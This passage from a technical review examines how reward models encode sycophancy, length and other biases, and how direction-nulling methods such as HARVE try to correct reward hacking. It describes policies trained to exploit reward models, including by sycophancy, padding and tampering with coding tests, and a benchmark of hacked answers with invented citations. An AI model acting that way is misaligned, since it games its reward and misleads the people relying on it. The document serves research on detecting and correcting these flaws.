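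Other measurements of this bias vary in quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the average rewards of 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, so the result doesn't depend on how polished a single answer is. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward on a significant portion of prompts containing misconceptions. Nadaf found that a Skywork model and ArmoRM strongly penalise sycophantic answers, but the test used only two pairs.

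Fein and colleagues used two rates to measure the effect of nulling. The *caving rate* is how often a reward model that was right without a suggestion switches to a wrong suggested answer. The *help rate* is how often a reward model that was wrong without a suggestion switches to a right suggested answer. The next table shows their results, averaged with equal weight over four sets of multiple-choice questions.

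| Reward model | Caving, original | Caving, nulled | Help, original | Help, nulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 29.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 26.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 25.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 25.6 |

On average, caving falls a little in every model and help falls much more, but the results differ widely between datasets. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, caving falls from 50.0 to 36.2 percent and help from 82.6 to 37.2 percent. On the school maths problems, the same model's help rate falls from 96.3 to 27.6 percent, while caving rises from 75.6 to 88.7 percent.

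Fein and colleagues conclude that the intervention can't reduce faulty agreement without reducing helpful agreement or causing other harm. They classify sycophancy as a "high-complexity" bias, one that is entangled with useful signals and hard to correct with linear methods.

### How the choice of questions creates a trade-off

Part of this trade-off comes from how the help rate is defined, since it counts only questions that the reward model gets wrong unaided. Removing deference completely would reduce the help rate to zero, because the model would ignore the user and go back to its own wrong answers.

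Suppose a reward model gives an answer 3 points for matching the user's suggestion and 2 points for being the answer it would have chosen without the suggestion. Nulling the agreement direction removes the 3 points.

| Case | Original scores | Scores after nulling |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, user wrong | Suggested answer 3, correct answer 2: caves | 0 and 2: correct |
| Model wrong, user right | Suggested answer 3, model's own answer 2: helped | 0 and 2: wrong |
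| Both right | Correct answer 5, others 0: correct | 2 and 0: correct |

In the first two cases, the user's suggestion conflicts with the model's own choice. Deference helps in one and harms in the other, so removing it must change both. In the third case, a correction could do avoidable damage, but in this example it does none. This case corresponds to the "right suggestion" column in the first results table. Fein and colleagues report those rates before nulling, but in their table of nulled results they give the help rate instead.

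A developer may still want some deference, because users sometimes know things that a reward model doesn't. Nulling the sycophancy direction in AllenAI-Llama-8B on MMLU avoids 13.8 errors for every 100 questions on which the model is right and the user is wrong, but adds 45.4 for every 100 on which the user is right and the model is wrong. If those were the only cases, nulling would reduce total errors when the first kind of question was more than 3.3 times as common as the second. That ratio depends on the users as well as the reward model.

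On maths, nulling seems to have removed some of AllenAI-Llama-8B's information about which answer is correct. The definition of the help rate doesn't explain this result, and caving would have fallen if nulling had removed only deference. After nulling, when the user suggests a wrong answer to a question the model had got right unaided, it picks the correct answer at most 11.3 percent of the time. When the user suggests the right answer to a question it had got wrong, it picks that answer 27.6 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

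This supports Fein and colleagues' claim that agreement is entangled with useful signals, but the examples may have caused the entanglement. The template doesn't specify whether the suggested answer is right. If the suggestions were right more often than the alternatives, the difference of means would capture correctness as well as agreement, just as a length direction captures quality when long and short answers differ in quality. Using equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions would remove this problem.

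The filter is also rather loose, because a reward model passes if it scores the correct option highest once, which guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. Papadatos and Freedman found that such screens can depend heavily on format. When they labelled the options A and B, Llama-2-7B-chat classified 100 percent of positive film reviews correctly but only 15 percent of negative ones. With the labels P and N, the figures were 75 and 96 percent. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a study of chat models, uses a stricter filter, keeping only questions that a model still answers correctly after the options are swapped.

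### Whether the two kinds of agreement can be separated

Fein and colleagues give further evidence that sycophancy is complex. They trained probes on the final activations to distinguish agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones. AUROC ranged from 0.491 for DeBERTa, which is no better than guessing, to 0.771 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Probes for length scored between 0.837 and 1.000.

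The length probes distinguish long answers from short ones, so the equivalent test for sycophancy would distinguish agreement from disagreement. The sycophancy probes instead have to detect whether an answer that agrees with the user is also false. Their weak results mean that no single direction in the final activation identifies sycophancy well. The example above didn't need such a direction, because nulling agreement was enough as long as the model's own assessment of the answer still contributed to the score.

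The test is also hard for a reason unrelated to sycophancy. The probe has to compare activations across prompts, because agreement with a right suggestion and agreement with a wrong one always follow different user messages. A reward model's training constrains only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The model could rank the correct answer first every time and still produce activations for the two kinds of agreement that overlap when a probe pools them across thousands of questions.

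Calling sycophancy itself "complex" seems too strong, because the results show only that removing one direction, built from one template, at the last layer doesn't correct it.

### Overlap with length exploits

A sycophancy direction might also be hard to isolate because it overlaps with directions for other biases. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers exploiting sycophancy and answers exploiting length bias "occupy nearly identical regions" of a reward model's activation space. Answers that cheat on coding tasks, for example by tampering with the tests, form a separate cluster nearby.

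They trained policies to exploit the reward model for high rewards, and at the same time trained a detector to recognise the exploits from the reward model's activations. The detector is a neural network with several layers, not a linear probe. The table shows how well detectors trained on one kind of exploit recognised other kinds (AUROC), and how often policies trained on one kind showed other kinds (percent).

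| Trained on | Detecting sycophancy | Detecting length exploits | Policy's sycophancy rate | Policy's length-exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exploit training | – | – | 36.2 | 8.1 |
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 72.4 | 35.2 |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 41.8 | 52.3 |
| Coding | 0.62 | 0.59 | 58.7 | 31.4 |

A detector trained on sycophancy detects length exploits almost as well as one trained on length exploits. Without a detector, the policy's sycophancy rate was 72.4 percent. When the researchers used a detector to reduce the reward for suspected exploits, the rate was 42.1 percent with the detector trained on length and 38.4 percent with the one trained on sycophancy.

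The evidence that the two exploits share a region is weaker because it comes from a t-SNE plot. t-SNE reduces thousands of dimensions to two and is designed to keep near neighbours together, but the distances between clusters can be misleading. The plot also doesn't give a direction for either exploit.

The detector's training data could also explain why it transferred from sycophancy to length. The "genuine" examples were preferred answers from a preference dataset, and the exploits were answers written by the trained policy. A detector could do well by recognising text from a heavily optimised policy, and that ability would carry over even if sycophancy and length had nothing else in common.

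The policies' behaviour doesn't match the plot very well either. Training on length raised sycophancy by 5.6 points, while training on coding raised it by 22.5. If sharing a region explained why one exploit leads to another, training on length should have raised it more.

Lamparth and colleagues note that sycophancy and length are statistically associated in language models' answers, but a reward model may still represent them differently. One could check this directly by building both directions from matched pairs and measuring how much nulling one direction changes the reward for the other property.

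### Sycophancy directions in chat models

Researchers have had more success with chat models, where they can change the activations during generation and check whether the model is still sycophantic. The reward model results lack a measurement of how such interventions affect correct agreement on questions the model can answer. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) provides something close to this for chat models.

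Buchan presented Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of 25 topics, in separate conversations. On some matters of taste, the model agreed with whatever the user claimed. For example, it agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Buchan built a difference-of-means direction from agreement and disagreement at layer 8 and used it to steer the model towards disagreement. Agreement on the sycophantic topics started at 93 percent and fell by 89 percent. Agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, started at 96 percent and fell by only 14 percent.

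The direction represents agreement in general, since steering with it reduces both kinds of agreement. Agreement with facts mostly survives, as it should if it doesn't depend only on this direction. Steering should also cause some loss because it pushes the model towards disagreement, while nulling only removes the pull towards agreement.

The result depends on the prompt, which in the main experiment asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5 percent before steering, and steering at half strength cut agreement with correct facts from 100 to 70 percent. Applying this correction everywhere would therefore do harm where there was almost no sycophancy to remove.

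Buchan also finds that the two kinds of agreement occupy largely different subspaces of the activations, although the steering direction doesn't separate them. The difference in subspaces may reflect topic more than sycophancy, because nearly all the sycophantic items were matters of taste and the others were matters of fact.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found that the effect of steering depends heavily on where in the network it is applied. They asked two small chat models factual questions and then challenged each answer with a remark such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The caving rate is the share of correct first answers that became incorrect. They trained probes at several places in each network and steered along the probes' directions. In the attention sublayers, which consist of many units called heads,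 they steered only the heads whose probes were most accurate.

| Intervention | Caving, Gemma-3-4B | Caving, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

In Gemma, the residual stream probe was 99.6 percent accurate, but steering along its direction did not reduce caving. The probe's accuracy may partly reflect wording, since answers that cave often begin with an apology. Steering the attention heads worked much better in Llama, halving the caving rate.

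The improvement in Gemma is less certain. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, in which case caving would have gone from 35 of 86 correct first answers to 31 of 90. On two other sets of questions, steering the heads lowered caving by 0.9 to 7.6 points. For Llama on MMLU, the instruction to stay truthful worked about as well as steering.

Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with one for truthfulness. Within individual attention heads, the two directions had an average cosine of −0.22, and they shared only about a third of their most informative heads. Steering towards truthfulness made Gemma's answers more accurate but didn't make it give in to pressure less. In this model at least, resistance to pressure is largely separate from factual accuracy, and a good correction to a reward model would need that separation.

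Fein and colleagues edited the residual stream after the last layer, and steering the residual stream also worked poorly in these chat models, so their failure may be due as much to where they intervened as to the nature of sycophancy. Steering a reward model's attention heads would test this, using a balanced mix of right and wrong suggestions and measuring helpful agreement on questions the model already gets right.

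## Comparing concept directions with the reward head

Nulling a direction in the final activation changes the score only if the direction has a component along w, the reward head's vector. A researcher can therefore compare a concept direction with w before editing anything. Nadaf built the reward-lens library around such comparisons and applied it to ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The latter, called Skywork in this section, is older than the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested. Nadaf used about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

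### Where in the network preferences appear

A standard tool for language models, the logit lens, applies the output layer to activations from earlier layers, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Nadaf's version uses the reward head instead. It takes the last token's activation h_ℓ after layer ℓ and computes w·h_ℓ + b. For a preference pair, the preferred answer's lead at that layer is

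Δ_ℓ = w·h_ℓ(preferred) − w·h_ℓ(rejected).

Nadaf counts the preference as formed at the first layer where Δ_ℓ reaches half of its final value, and expresses that layer as a fraction of the network's depth. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this depth, along with the average size of the final difference in each model's own units.

| Type of pair | Skywork, depth | Skywork, final difference | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, final difference |
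|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, preferences form around the 29th of 32 layers, which Nadaf takes as a sign of a single mechanism near the output. In ArmoRM, they form earlier and at more variable depths, which Nadaf attributes to the model's 19 separate scores.

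These depths show when the difference between two answers becomes readable along w. The model may have computed which answer is better well before that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit lens assumes earlier layers already hold information in the format the output layer expects. A middle layer could represent the preference along another direction, and finding it would take a new probe trained on that layer.

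ArmoRM's pattern may also come partly from how Nadaf defines the depth. If the final difference is close to zero, a small fluctuation in an early layer can exceed half of that difference and count as the point where the preference formed. ArmoRM's four depths are in the same order as its four final differences. Correctness has the smallest difference, the earliest depth and the widest spread.

### Contribution and effect

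Nadaf also split each score into the contributions of the model's 64 sublayers. The split is exact for the score without the final normalisation, which Nadaf treats as part of w. In both models, the last feed-forward sublayer is among the ten largest contributions to the lead in at least 192 of the 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the two feed-forward sublayers before it are among the ten largest nearly as often.

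Nadaf used activation patching to test whether sublayers with large contributions also have large causal effects on the score. As the model processes the preferred answer, Nadaf replaces one sublayer's output with that sublayer's output on the rejected answer. The later layers then recompute, and the change in the score is the patching effect. Nadaf patched each of the 64 sublayers and compared their ranking by size of contribution with their ranking by size of patching effect. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

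| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

A sublayer's contribution did not predict the effect of changing it. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward sublayer contributed 5.60 points to the lead, but Nadaf reports that patching the late feed-forward sublayers had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward sublayer changed the score by 30.31 points.

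A contribution measures only a component's direct effect, while patching measures its total effect, so the two can differ. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines the direct effect as the change in the output when every other component's value stays fixed, and the total effect as the change when later components can respond.

Suppose an early sublayer outputs 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the rejected one, in a coordinate where w is zero. A later sublayer multiplies that number by 5 and writes the result in a coordinate where w is 1. The early sublayer contributes nothing to the lead and the later one contributes all 5 points, but patching either of them removes the whole lead. If a third sublayer writes 5 in the same coordinate for the preferred answer whenever the second one doesn't, patching the second sublayer has no effect on the lead, although it still contributes 5 points.

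Earlier studies of language models found gaps of both kinds. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found that total effects in the Chinchilla model followed direct effects "only somewhat", and that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that later components often partly compensate when researchers disable an attention head. The projection seems less of a problem. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) obtained largely similar results in GPT-2 from projecting onto the output and from measuring direct effects by intervention.

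So there are good reasons for the advice in Nadaf's documentation to explore with contributions and confirm important claims with patching. The correlations are much weaker evidence, because each comes from a single preference pair, the first in its category, and each mean covers only three pairs. The −0.445 correlation has a p-value of 0.0002, but that treats the 64 sublayers as the sample and doesn't indicate whether another pair would give a similar result. Patching every sublayer takes about 30 minutes per pair, so 20 pairs per category would take 30 hours for each model.

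### A problem with the last sublayer

Nadaf attributes the small effects of late sublayers to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for whatever the patch removes. This can't be right for the last feed-forward sublayer, because only the final normalisation and the reward head come after it. Its total effect should therefore be close to its direct effect. If it contributes 5.60 points to the lead, patching in its output from the rejected answer should change the score by roughly that much.

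The cause may be how the library handles answers of different lengths. It copies activations position by position from the start and stops when the shorter text ends. But the score depends on the last feed-forward sublayer only at the last token. When the preferred answer is longer, the copying stops before that token, so patching this sublayer doesn't change the score.

Early sublayers don't have this problem, because attention carries the changes from all the overwritten positions to the last token. The procedure could therefore make late sublayers look unimportant and early ones important, which would lower the correlation with contributions. Copying the rejected answer's last-token output to the preferred answer's last token would avoid this for late sublayers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) also describes a way to measure direct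 effects separately, by swapping a component's output only in the final sum. Running both versions would show how much of the gap comes from later layers responding to the swap.

The 30.31-point effect is also suspicious because it is nearly five times the average 6.4-point difference for helpfulness pairs. The patch inserts first-layer features from one text at positions that hold another text's words, which never happens in normal use. Part of the effect may be the model's response to an incoherent input.

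Causal tests can cover far more data than this. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. They then set to zero the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each kind of data. Accuracy fell by 12 points on harmlessness tasks in the harmlessness models, and by 7 points on helpfulness tasks in the helpfulness models. Nearly half of these neurons were the same for both objectives. The same design could settle Nadaf's question, but these results don't, because Tanwar and Atanasova chose neurons by activation and not by contribution to the score.

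### Six directions that all point the same way

Nadaf also built difference-of-means directions of length 1 for six concepts. The table lists each direction's cosine with w and its *causal slope*, the change in score per unit of the direction added to the activation. The ratios are calculated from Nadaf's figures.

| Concept | Skywork, cosine | Skywork, slope | Skywork, ratio | ArmoRM, cosine | ArmoRM, slope | ArmoRM, ratio |
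|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.10 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.10 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.08 |

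All six Skywork cosines are far larger than is typical for a random direction. Skywork appears to reward both confidence and hedging, even though they are opposites.

A component shared by all six directions would explain this. Suppose the confidence direction is s + c and the hedging direction is s − c, where c is the difference between confident and hedged wording and s is whatever else the positive examples have in common. The dot products of s and c with w, divided by the length of w, are then 0.253 and 0.008. Their sum is the confidence direction's cosine, 0.261, and their difference is the hedging direction's, 0.245. On this assumption, about 97 percent of the confidence direction's alignment with w comes from s rather than from confident wording.

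The shared part could be general quality, if the positive examples tended to be better written or more complete. Nadaf's other results are consistent with this. In Skywork, the directions built from preferred and rejected answers in each of the four RewardBench categories have cosines of 0.53 to 0.92 with each other.

Nadaf's own paired tests also conflict with the directions. In each test, the reward model scores two versions of an answer that are meant to differ in one respect. Skywork scored the shorter version higher than the longer one, the hedged version higher than the confident one, and an honest correction higher than flattering agreement with a false claim. Yet the directions for verbosity, confidence and agreement all have positive cosines with the reward head, and agreement has the highest of the six.

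For agreement, Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That is possible, but the shared component would explain all three conflicts.

The paired tests are too small to be conclusive. The sycophancy test used two pairs and gave an effect size (Cohen's d) of −5.82. Cohen's d here is the mean score difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so with two pairs it mainly measures how similar the two differences are. For example, penalties of 10 and 13 points give the same d as penalties of 0.10 and 0.13. A t-test on the sycophancy result gives a p-value of roughly 0.1.

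*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison on the same Skywork model, using 550 contrasting pairs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to build directions for eleven concepts. The cosine with w was 0.49 for helpfulness, 0.46 for factuality, 0.42 for safety and 0.25 for confidence, close to Nadaf's figure. It was −0.39 for repetition and −0.40 for sycophancy, which fits the paired test better than Nadaf's agreement direction does.

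These directions also overlap heavily. Eldagla and colleagues report an effective rank of 1.54 for five concepts related to quality. Effective rank estimates the number of independent directions in a set, so these five amount to little more than one. The cosine between safety and "values" is 0.98. The negative cosine for sycophancy might therefore mean only that the sycophantic examples were worse answers overall.

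The directions also depend on which model writes the examples. When two Claude models wrote examples from identical prompts, the two models' directions had a cosine of 0.76 for confidence and −0.25 for repetition. Directions built from separate halves of one model's examples had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the disagreement.

Two confidence directions with a cosine of 0.76 can still lead to different conclusions about the reward head. If one has a cosine of 0.25 with w, the other could have any cosine with w between −0.44 and 0.82. Eldagla and colleagues recommend naming the model that wrote the examples or averaging over several such models.

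Averaging won't remove a component that every writer's positive examples share. Matched pairs like the ones Fein and colleagues used for hedging would be better for removing it.

### What the causal slopes add

For Skywork, the ratio of each slope to its cosine is between 2.82 and 2.95. With a linear head, this ratio should be constant, because the slope along a unit vector v is w·v, which equals the cosine times the length of w. The ratio of about 2.9 is then the effective length of w, after allowing for the final normalisation. The normalisation and rounding could account for the variation.

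This prediction applies only if Nadaf added the directions at or near the end of the network. According to the paper's appendix, the library builds a direction at the final layer by default, rescales it to length 1 and adds it to the last token's activation at the chosen layer. Nadaf mentions no other setting for these results, and the nearly constant ratio strongly suggests that Nadaf used the default.

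The slopes are therefore the cosines in different units, not independent evidence that Skywork uses these concepts. A linear head gives a nearly straight line for any direction added at this point. Nadaf nevertheless considers the straight line for agreement, over α from −2 to 2, a strong signal that the model represents agreement linearly. A random direction would typically have a slope of about 0.05, positive or negative.

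Adding the directions at a middle layer would be a real test, because the slope might no longer match the cosine there and a straight line would be informative.

The slopes also don't measure how much agreement affects Skywork's choices, because that depends on how far real answers differ along the direction. The library computes the average distance between the positive and negative examples, but Nadaf's results don't include it.

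### Why ArmoRM's figures are so small

ArmoRM's slopes are less than 1 percent of Skywork's, largely because its scores are on a different scale. When Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM's gating network on preference pairs, they multiplied the score by a learned factor that started at 100. Multiplying by 100 turns ArmoRM's average differences of 0.02 to 0.10 into 2 to 10 points, similar to Skywork's 4.5 to 9.4.

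The scale of w can't explain the small cosines, because multiplying w by a constant doesn't change them. Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM's reward doesn't align cleanly with any single concept direction. But ArmoRM has no single w, and these cosines compare the concept directions with the plain average of its 19 vectors.

The slopes suggest that this average is a poor substitute. If ArmoRM's score depended on the average vector, the ratio of slope to cosine would be constant, as it is for Skywork, but it ranges from 0.046 for agreement to 0.102 for confidence. ArmoRM's slopes therefore add information that the cosines don't, since they measure how the actual score responds. ArmoRM's depths and contributions rely on the same average, so they are doubtful too.

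Researchers can easily compare concept directions with the wrong vector. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for an earlier method used a column of an internal feed-forward matrix in place of the reward head.

ArmoRM's training may also lower its cosines. Skywork's head and the layers below it were trained together, which can align the differences between good and bad answers with w. Wang and colleagues instead fitted ArmoRM's 19 outputs to a frozen backbone. Eldagla and colleagues similarly froze Skywork and fitted a new direction to people's choices in two preference datasets. The new direction's cosines with the eleven concepts were all below 0.08 in absolute value, much like ArmoRM's, while the original head's reached 0.49.

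The new direction's scores were still closely related to the old head's. On Community Alignment, one of the datasets, the scores had a correlation of 0.75, even though the cosine between the new direction and the head was only 0.055. The new direction also predicted people's choices better, with 70.5 percent accuracy compared with 63.6 percent for the head.

Removing the small component along the old head reduced the new direction's accuracy to 66.3 percent and the correlation to 0.08. That component makes up 0.3 percent of the direction's squared length but accounted for more than half of its advantage over the head, presumably because answers differ so much along w. ArmoRM's small cosines could hide important influences in the same way.

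Comparing ArmoRM with FsfairX would be an easy way to check how much the fitting method matters. The two models share a backbone, so the six concept directions would be identical in both, but FsfairX has a single head trained together with the layers below. If the directions' cosines with that head were close to Skywork's, ArmoRM's low figures would reflect how Wang and colleagues fitted its outputs and how Nadaf averaged them, rather than a lack of concept directions in its activations.

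## Removing directions linked to reward hacking

The cosine between a direction and the reward head measures how strongly an edit would change the scores, not whether the new scores would be better. Liu and colleagues make the edit with their method, HARVE, and count how many wrong comparisons it corrects. HARVE targets flaws that allow *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting the reward model instead of answering well. It starts from comparisons that a particular reward model gets wrong, whereas Fein and colleagues started from a named bias such as length.

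### RewardHackBench

The accompanying benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs, each with a good ("gold") answer and a flawed ("hacked") one. Of these, 784 deal with law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and gold answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each gold answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The hacked answers average 1.01 times as many words as the gold ones.

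These professional pairs cover eight flaws:

- invented sources
- added legal jargon
- citations that don't support the point
- a missing element of a legal test
- a reversed burden of proof
- reasoning slanted towards the outcome the user wants
- disclaimers in place of an answer
- hedges such as "likely" or "generally" removed

In one pair, a tenant whose home has mould and unreliable heating asks about defences against eviction. Both answers give similar advice, but the hacked one supports it with a court case that doesn't exist.

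The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test of how well models judge whether an answer follows its instruction. They cover five more flaws, such as a fluent answer to a related question. Liu and colleagues used these pairs unchanged, so only the professional pairs are closely matched in length.

Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the gold answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 percent of the test pairs. Some fell far below these averages on hedging. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the properly hedged answer to the one without hedges only 21.4 percent of the time, and FsfairX only 40.0 percent. This fits the penalty on hedging that Fein and colleagues found in other models.

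### How HARVE edits the head

The researchers used 157 professional pairs to find directions, 79 to choose the strength of the edit and the remaining 548 for testing, along with all the LLMBar pairs. For each reward model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pick the three or four professional flaws on which the model does worst in the training pairs.
2. For each flaw k, keep only the *fooled* pairs, in which the model scores the hacked answer higher.
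3. Average h_hacked − h_gold over those pairs and rescale the result to length 1, which gives a direction vₖ.
4. Build the matrix P that projects onto the span of these directions.
5. Replace the reward head w with w − αPw.

This is equivalent to nulling the directions in the final activation, and it needs no further training. It also uses only about 20 training pairs per flaw, of which nine on average fool the model. Four of the 31 directions are based on only three pairs each.

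### Results on targeted flaws

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the gold answer higher, before and after the edit. The last column covers the Hard part of RM-Bench.

| Reward model | α | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
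| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX (8B) | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

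Every model improves on its targeted flaws by at least 15 points, far more than chance would produce with roughly 270 test pairs per model. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points, 13.7 more than the better of two fine-tuning baselines, and a gain of 2.4 points on RM-Bench. The corresponding figures from their detailed results are higher, at 24.0, 16.6 and 5.3 points, perhaps because the headline figures come from an earlier round of experiments. RM-Mistral accounts for almost half of the total RM-Bench gain.

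The fine-tuning baselines were fairly weak. They used small adapters trained on 628 or 942 preference pairs for three passes at a low learning rate, and they froze the reward head, the one part of the model that HARVE edits. The better baseline improved the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 by only 2.2 points on its targeted flaws. A more informative comparison would fit only the reward head to the same pairs by logistic regression, which also takes little compute.

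### Other flaws and RM-Bench

Performance on untargeted flaws improved in five of the eight models, although the paper says it improved in all eight. After the edit, GRM-Llama-3.2 got 3 more pairs wrong, Skywork-Llama-3.1 got 11 more and the larger InternLM2 got 13 more, out of about 690 to 700. These losses are small, and the eight models gained 1.0 point on average. But the better fine-tuning baseline outperformed HARVE on untargeted flaws in five of the eight models, perhaps because it was trained on all the professional flaws.

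The LLMBar pairs are a better test of whether the edit transfers. GPT-5-mini wrote every hacked professional answer by rewriting a gold one, so a penalty on signs of rewriting would improve results on every professional flaw but shouldn't help on LLMBar. On LLMBar, accuracy on off-topic answers rose by an average of 5.7 points, mostly in three models that started near 50 percent, while accuracy on polished answers with hidden errors fell by 1.1 points. The edit therefore transfers to some other flaws, but not reliably.

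The RM-Bench results are harder to interpret because they cover only the Hard part, in which the incorrect answer always has the more elaborate style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also defines an Easy part, in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that penalised elaborate answers regardless of correctness would therefore do well on Hard and badly on Easy.

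Other corrections show this trade-off. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3 points on Hard across six reward models. In the comparison that Wang and colleagues published with their reweighting method, one of those models gained 10.3 points on Hard and lost 5.5 on Easy. HARVE's gains may come with a similar loss, which Easy results would show.

RM-Bench wasn't fully independent of the tuning either. An appendix describes it as an out-of-sample test, but the researchers also say they chose α by balancing accuracy on the targeted flaws against performance on RM-Bench. Even with that check, scores fell in some subjects. GRM-Llama-3.2 rose from 31.8 to 64.3 percent on chat questions but fell from 36.2 to 28.9 percent on maths.

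### Removing a direction and reversing it

Liu and colleagues describe the edit as reducing the head's sensitivity to features of hacked answers. This is accurate for α between 0 and 1. Each vₖ lies in the span that P projects onto, so Pvₖ = vₖ, and the edited head's weight along it is

(w − αPw)·vₖ = (1 − α)(w·vₖ).

As with nulling, an α above 1 therefore turns a reward into a penalty, and all eight chosen values are above 1. At 1.10, the penalty is a tenth as large as the original reward. At RM-Mistral's 2.50, it is one and a half times as large, which makes the score more sensitive to these directions than it was originally. A difference that used to raise an answer's score by 2 points now lowers it by 3.

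The same formula explains why setting α above 1 helps on the benchmark. In the fooled training pairs for a flaw, the hacked answers' average lead is proportional to w·vₖ. Setting α to 1 reduces that average to zero but still leaves some hacked answers ahead, and a larger α pushes more of them behind. A larger α is reasonable if the directions represent only flaws. But if the direction for unsupported citations also represents citations in general, the edited model will penalise good citations too.

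Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) later introduced *BiasReducer*, which also edits the reward head. They describe strengths above 1 as going beyond the point where the score and the attribute are uncorrelated. Correcting one attribute per dataset at a strength of exactly 1 raised average accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 7.7, 12.6 and 4.1 points. With a separately chosen strength for each attribute, the gains were 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. Simple removal, at a strength of 1, therefore achieved much of the improvement in these tests. The same comparison for HARVE would show how much of its gain depends on reversal.

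### Selecting pairs that fool the model

HARVE justifies using only fooled pairs by comparing the resulting directions with w. Averaged over the 31 directions, the cosine with w is −0.05 when the directions are computed from all the training pairs and +0.24 when they are computed from only the fooled ones. HARVE concludes that fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards in hacked answers.

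The increase follows from the selection. A pair fools the model exactly when

w·(h_hacked − h_gold) > 0,

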